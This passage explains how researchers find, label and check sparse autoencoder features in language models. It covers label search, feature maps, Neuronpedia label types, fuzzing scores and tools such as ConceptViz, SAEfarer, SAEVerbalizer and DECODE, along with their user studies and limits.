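At two minutes a card, the 16,384 features of a fairly small SAE would take one person about 546 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. An SAE with 262,144 features would take more than four years. People therefore open only a small fraction of the cards, and they often choose them by label. Language models write most of the labels, so a bad label can mean nobody opens the card.

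### Finding the cards worth opening

Searching the labels is the quickest way to start. An embedding model converts the query and every label into vectors that reflect their meaning, and the software lists the labels whose vectors are closest to the query's. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors with 3,072 entries. A query such as "interest" could refer to loans, hobbies or attention, so the system has GPT-4o suggest a more precise wording. For "plant", GPT-4o suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The search covers only the labels, so a feature that fires on plants but has the label "scientific text" would appear far down the list.

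Running a text through the model avoids this problem, because the results depend on which features fire. Neuronpedia's example is a sentence about *Great Expectations*, and the site lists the features with the highest activations first by default. The newer search by token covers only one SAE at a time, as Lin points out, so someone who doesn't know which layer to look in has to repeat the search. The results can also include features with no clear connection to the topic. In one ConceptViz example, a user looked for features that fired on "Superman" and "Batman" and found feature 12945, whose top examples covered a range of unrelated subjects.

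Users can also sort features by a statistic, which works best if the statistic relates to their question. SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, does this for a model that classifies news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For each of 6,144 features, it compares the model's predictions with the true categories on the articles that activate the feature. A user who selects "predicted Business, actually Sci/Tech" sees the features ranked by the share of their activating articles that the model got wrong in this way.

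Ranking features by the share of their articles that were misclassified can favour rare features. A feature that fires on three articles, all misclassified, would rank above one that fires on 400 articles, 300 of them misclassified. The ranking also doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires, and it can't show that the feature caused the mistakes.

### Maps of features

A map lets people browse features without a query. PAIR, a Google research group, published a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2. Colours mark clusters of features, and a language model named the clusters. The map shows at a glance that many of the features concern programming.

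The map uses UMAP, a method designed to arrange points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. Some distortion is unavoidable because four features with mutually perpendicular directions are all equally far apart, which is impossible for four points on a flat page. An SAE has thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat map has to show some pairs as closer than others when they aren't.

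In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorted how close they were. The researchers add a second view, a ball mapper, which covers the features with overlapping balls. Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and a link joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. The links are more trustworthy than positions on a flat map, but they depend on the size of the balls. By default, the software shrinks large balls until none holds more than five features.

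Maps also differ in how they position features. Yan and colleagues position features by their directions, although they use labels to select which features to include. Li and colleagues position them by the vectors of their labels, so neighbours on their map have similar labels but may have little else in common. A mislabelled feature therefore ends up in the wrong part of the map, among features that make its label look plausible.

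### What the labelling model is shown

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the same kind of examples that a person would see on the card, so the label misses whatever the sampling left out. Using a better model doesn't solve this, because it would be given the same examples.

Language models do this work because they are cheap. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. With Llama, each label would cost less than a tenth of a cent. By comparison, two minutes of an expert's time cost $2.33 at $70 an hour, the rate in one study described below.

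Neuronpedia prints the type of each label beside it, so readers can see what evidence the labelling model had. The oldest type compared here, *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts the method OpenAI used for neurons in 2023. In May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits* added promoted tokens and a request for shorter labels. Three other types, *np_max-act*, *np_max-act-logits* (described earlier) and *np_acts-logits-general*, show the model the token with the strongest activation and the text around it.

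| Label type | Examples | Promoted tokens | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | Tokens paired with their activations | No | OpenAI's default prompts |
| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | Tokens paired with their activations | Yes | Be concise and leave out "phrases related to" |
| *np_max-act* | Strongest token, with 24 tokens of text around it | No | Be concise |
| *np_max-act-logits* | Same as *np_max-act* | Top 10 | Imitates Anthropic's labelling method |
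| *np_acts-logits-general* | Same as *np_max-act* | Top 10 | Few, for more capable models |

None of these descriptions mentions a deliberate sample of weak activations or of texts on which the feature is silent.

Different models can write different labels even when the label type is the same. For feature 3553 of an SAE for Gemma 2B, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label about economic agreements or negotiations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote labels about place names. For another feature, in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. Both labels appear beside the snippet "study population was non-consecutively included". One model seems to have described a piece of a word and the other the kind of text it came from. Disagreement like this is a good reason to open the card. Agreement between labels is weaker evidence, as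 is agreement between people who read the same card.

An accurate label can also fail to help people choose between features. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the label "cute" to three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a search for "cute" returns all three without showing how they differ. For a model trained only on Python, Neuronpedia's existing methods produced labels such as "snippets of code", which would fit almost any of its features. The site's developers wrote a new prompt for Python to get more specific labels. Another option is to ask for exclusions, as Liu and colleagues do when their agent describes what activates a feature. A label for the invented cooking feature might then be "cooking temperatures, but not times or quantities".

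### How labels are scored

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* is an implementation of the fuzzing test described earlier. A language model judges the highlighting in 100 activating snippets and in 100 non-activating ones with random tokens highlighted. The score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$TP/P$ is the share of activating snippets that the judge accepts, and $TN/N$ is the share of non-activating snippets that it rejects. If the judge accepts 84 of 100 activating snippets and rejects 70 of 100 non-activating ones, the score is 0.77. A label such as "words" might lead the judge to accept every snippet, which would score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

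The choice of non-activating snippets affects a label's score as much as the choice of activating ones. Suppose the cooking-temperature feature is labeled "cooking", and a judge uses that label to decide whether the feature fires on each snippet as a whole. The judge accepts 95 of 100 activating snippets and rejects 97 of 100 random ones, for a score of 0.96. If the random snippets are replaced with recipes that don't activate the feature, the judge might reject only 10 of them, and the score would fall to about 0.53. Testing against random text therefore doesn't reveal that the label is too vague.

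*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder test of this kind, which uses up to 50 snippets where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also uses two language models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, to test each other's labels rather than their own.

All of these tests concern when a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues also proposed intervention scoring, which tests whether a label describes the effect of changing the feature. They found that it could explain some features that the usual tests miss.

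### Labels from the feature's direction

In August 2026, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, showed that a language model can learn to label a feature without seeing any examples. The model reads a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". At one layer, the researchers add the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activity vector $\mathbf{h}$ at each of the last four tokens:

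$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

The number $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activity vectors at those tokens, so with $\alpha$ at 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activity vector. The model then completes the prompt with a label. The researchers taught it this task by training the layers after that point on features that already had good labels on Neuronpedia.

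They tested the method on features left out of the training. A language model judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. For layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

| Features used for training | 1,000 features with good labels | 1,000 with very good labels | 200 with very good labels, from the start of the SAE's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
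| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The last group scored highest, which may reflect the Matryoshka training of these SAEs.

The main gain is in computation, because once the model has learned the task, it can label a new feature from one short prompt, without a search through millions of tokens. Without more training, the same model also labeled features from a smaller SAE for the same layer, and 57% to 66% of its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. Its labels were sometimes more specific than the existing ones. For a feature whose strongest token is always "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new label is "forever".

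The percentages are hard to interpret as accuracy because the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, or strongly associated with them. The Neuronpedia labels also came from top examples, so the model may have learned their faults. Results were worse in later layers, and agreement for layer 53 was about 25% to 27% on the two large test sets. Meng and colleagues didn't test whether the new labels predict where features fire. They may not always do so, because a feature's effects can differ from its triggers. Readers also get no snippets to check the label against.

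While preparing the training data, the researchers examined 200 random features from an SAE with about 262,000 features for layer 31 of the same model. They saw no coherent pattern in the top examples for 155 of them. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate Neuronpedia label and 22 an inaccurate one. Only 11.5% of the features therefore had both a clear pattern and a correct label (95% confidence interval about 8% to 17%). The sample comes from one layer of one SAE, and stricter or more lenient readers would get a different figure, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who searches by label. The test sets above contain only features that had passed a filter for good labels.

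### Two systems for exploring features

ConceptViz, from September 2025, helps a user find a feature for a concept and then test that feature. Its most useful panel for checking labels is a grid that ranks snippets by how strongly they activate the feature on one axis and by how similar they are to the label on the other. A snippet with high activation and low similarity may show something that the label leaves out. A snippet with low activation and high similarity suggests that the label is too broad.

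Li and colleagues demonstrate the grid on a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One snippet, about a factory, activated the feature strongly but had little similarity to the label. The feature responds to the word "plant", whether it means a living plant or a factory. The grid let the user find this snippet without searching through all the others.

Twelve computer science students tried the system. They had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. Their average ratings on the ten questions were between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. One student said that relevant and irrelevant features weren't clearly separated on the map. The study didn't compare the system with another tool, and it reported the students' opinions but not whether they interpreted the features correctly.

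*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2026, reports a smaller but longer evaluation of SAEfarer. Five PhD students each joined a two-hour video call that included 30 minutes to explore the news model. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "Good" on a standard scale.

The students' difficulties are more informative than the score. Several wanted to read the whole article because they couldn't tell from a snippet whether the model or the article's official category was wrong. Snippets copied into the test box sometimes produced different activations from those on the card. Most students wanted to see all the features active on one text, and three wanted to search for features by the tokens they fire on. One student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

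### Spreading a few judgements to every feature

DECODE, published by Kim and colleagues in November 2026, tries to get a human judgement on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B without anyone reading every card. An expert judges a small number of features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest.

Each feature comes with labels from three language models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has three scores, from fuzzing, detection and a comparison of the label's meaning with the snippets. The system also measures how far the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases, gives each model a total weight of 1 to divide equally among its phrases, and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group's score is

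$$S_k = \frac{m_k - 1}{2}\,w_k$$

where $m_k$ is the number of models in the group and $w_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. The feature's agreement score is the sum of these divided by 3. Suppose GPT writes "missing data", Llama writes "missing items" and "legal text", and Gemini writes "numbers". The two "missing" phrases form a group with a weight of 1.5 and a score of 0.75, while the other phrases score 0. The agreement score is 0.25, and it would be 1 if all three models agreed on everything.

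The expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions, then checks whether the labels fit the examples, and finally looks for the cause if they don't. In each of these three stages, the system suggests typical cases first, then cases where the classifier's prediction is uncertain, and then cases where several classifiers' predictions differ.

Three interpretability researchers each completed the process in about two hours, making between 138 and 168 judgements at roughly half a minute to a minute each. The classifier then filled in the rest:

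| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared pattern in the wording or spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
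| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

In all three totals, close to half of the features are "well-explained" and most of the others are "noisy activation". If that is right, better prompts for the labelling models would help relatively few features, and the SAE itself needs improving. But these totals depend heavily on the classifier. Noisy features were only 18% to 24% of those the experts placed in a final category themselves, but 43% to 46% after the classifier had finished. The experts' features weren't a random sample, so the two shares needn't match.

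To check the categories, one of the researchers who built DECODE judged the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. This researcher didn't see the experts' answers but did consult written reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories counted as much as common ones:

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
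|---|---|
| Automated scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's additions | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's own judgements | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's additions | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' judgements were far better than the ones the classifier added, partly because the classifier never sees the text. In the last two stages, it sees 11 numbers for each feature, such as label scores and activation statistics, which may not show whether a label missed a spelling pattern or a topic. The system also chose difficult features for the experts, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones. The combined result of 0.62 doesn't show whether it does, because at least one of the three experts judged each of the 233 features by hand. One expert suggested having a person check a random sample of the classifier's decisions.

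Human judgement helped most with noisy features. The experts identified 67% to 87% of them, compared with 10% for automated scoring alone. Automated scoring classified 58% of the noisy features as "well-explained", so filtering by score can leave in many features that have no clear pattern. It did better on features that really were well explained, identifying 84% of them compared with 55% to 75% for the experts. Agreement among the experts was moderate to substantial, and they disagreed mostly because some were stricter than others about what counts as noise.

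### When the label comes first

Anyone who finds a feature by searching for "plant" has read the label before the card opens, so they may check the examples for that phrase instead of looking for a pattern. They may then notice the examples that fit and excuse the others. Checking for a phrase can also lead a reader to reject correct labels, as it did for the DECODE expert who read the label phrases first.

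Scores had little effect on the experts' first impressions. Two of the three largely ignored the scores. The third looked at the examples again when a score was low, but found no new pattern and never changed a judgement.

Kim and colleagues recommend that software show the evidence before the labels. DECODE itself does this only partly, because its first stage prints the best-scoring label above each feature's examples. Researchers could test the effect of the order directly by putting wrong labels on some cards and showing the label to half the readers before the examples and to the other half after them. If the first group accepted more wrong labels, the difference would measure how much seeing the label first had influenced their reading.

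### When to rely on the label

A label is usually enough for choosing which cards to read, because a wrong one wastes only a couple of minutes. Labels can also support a rough count if someone checks a random sample. Suppose 400 labels mention medicine, and a reader opens 50 of those cards at random and finds that 30 of the labels are right. The estimate is then that about 240 of the 400 features concern medicine, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 185 to 290. This doesn't include medical features whose labels don't mention medicine.

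Someone has to open a feature's card before making a claim about that feature or choosing between features with similar labels. Using the feature to steer a model also requires testing its effects, and using it to monitor a model requires testing its weaker activations and the cases it misses.

If a search finds nothing, the SAE may have no feature for the concept, or it may have one with a poor label or none. Before concluding that the feature is missing, a reader should run several texts that contain the concept through the model, check more than one layer, and open the cards of the features that fire on those texts.
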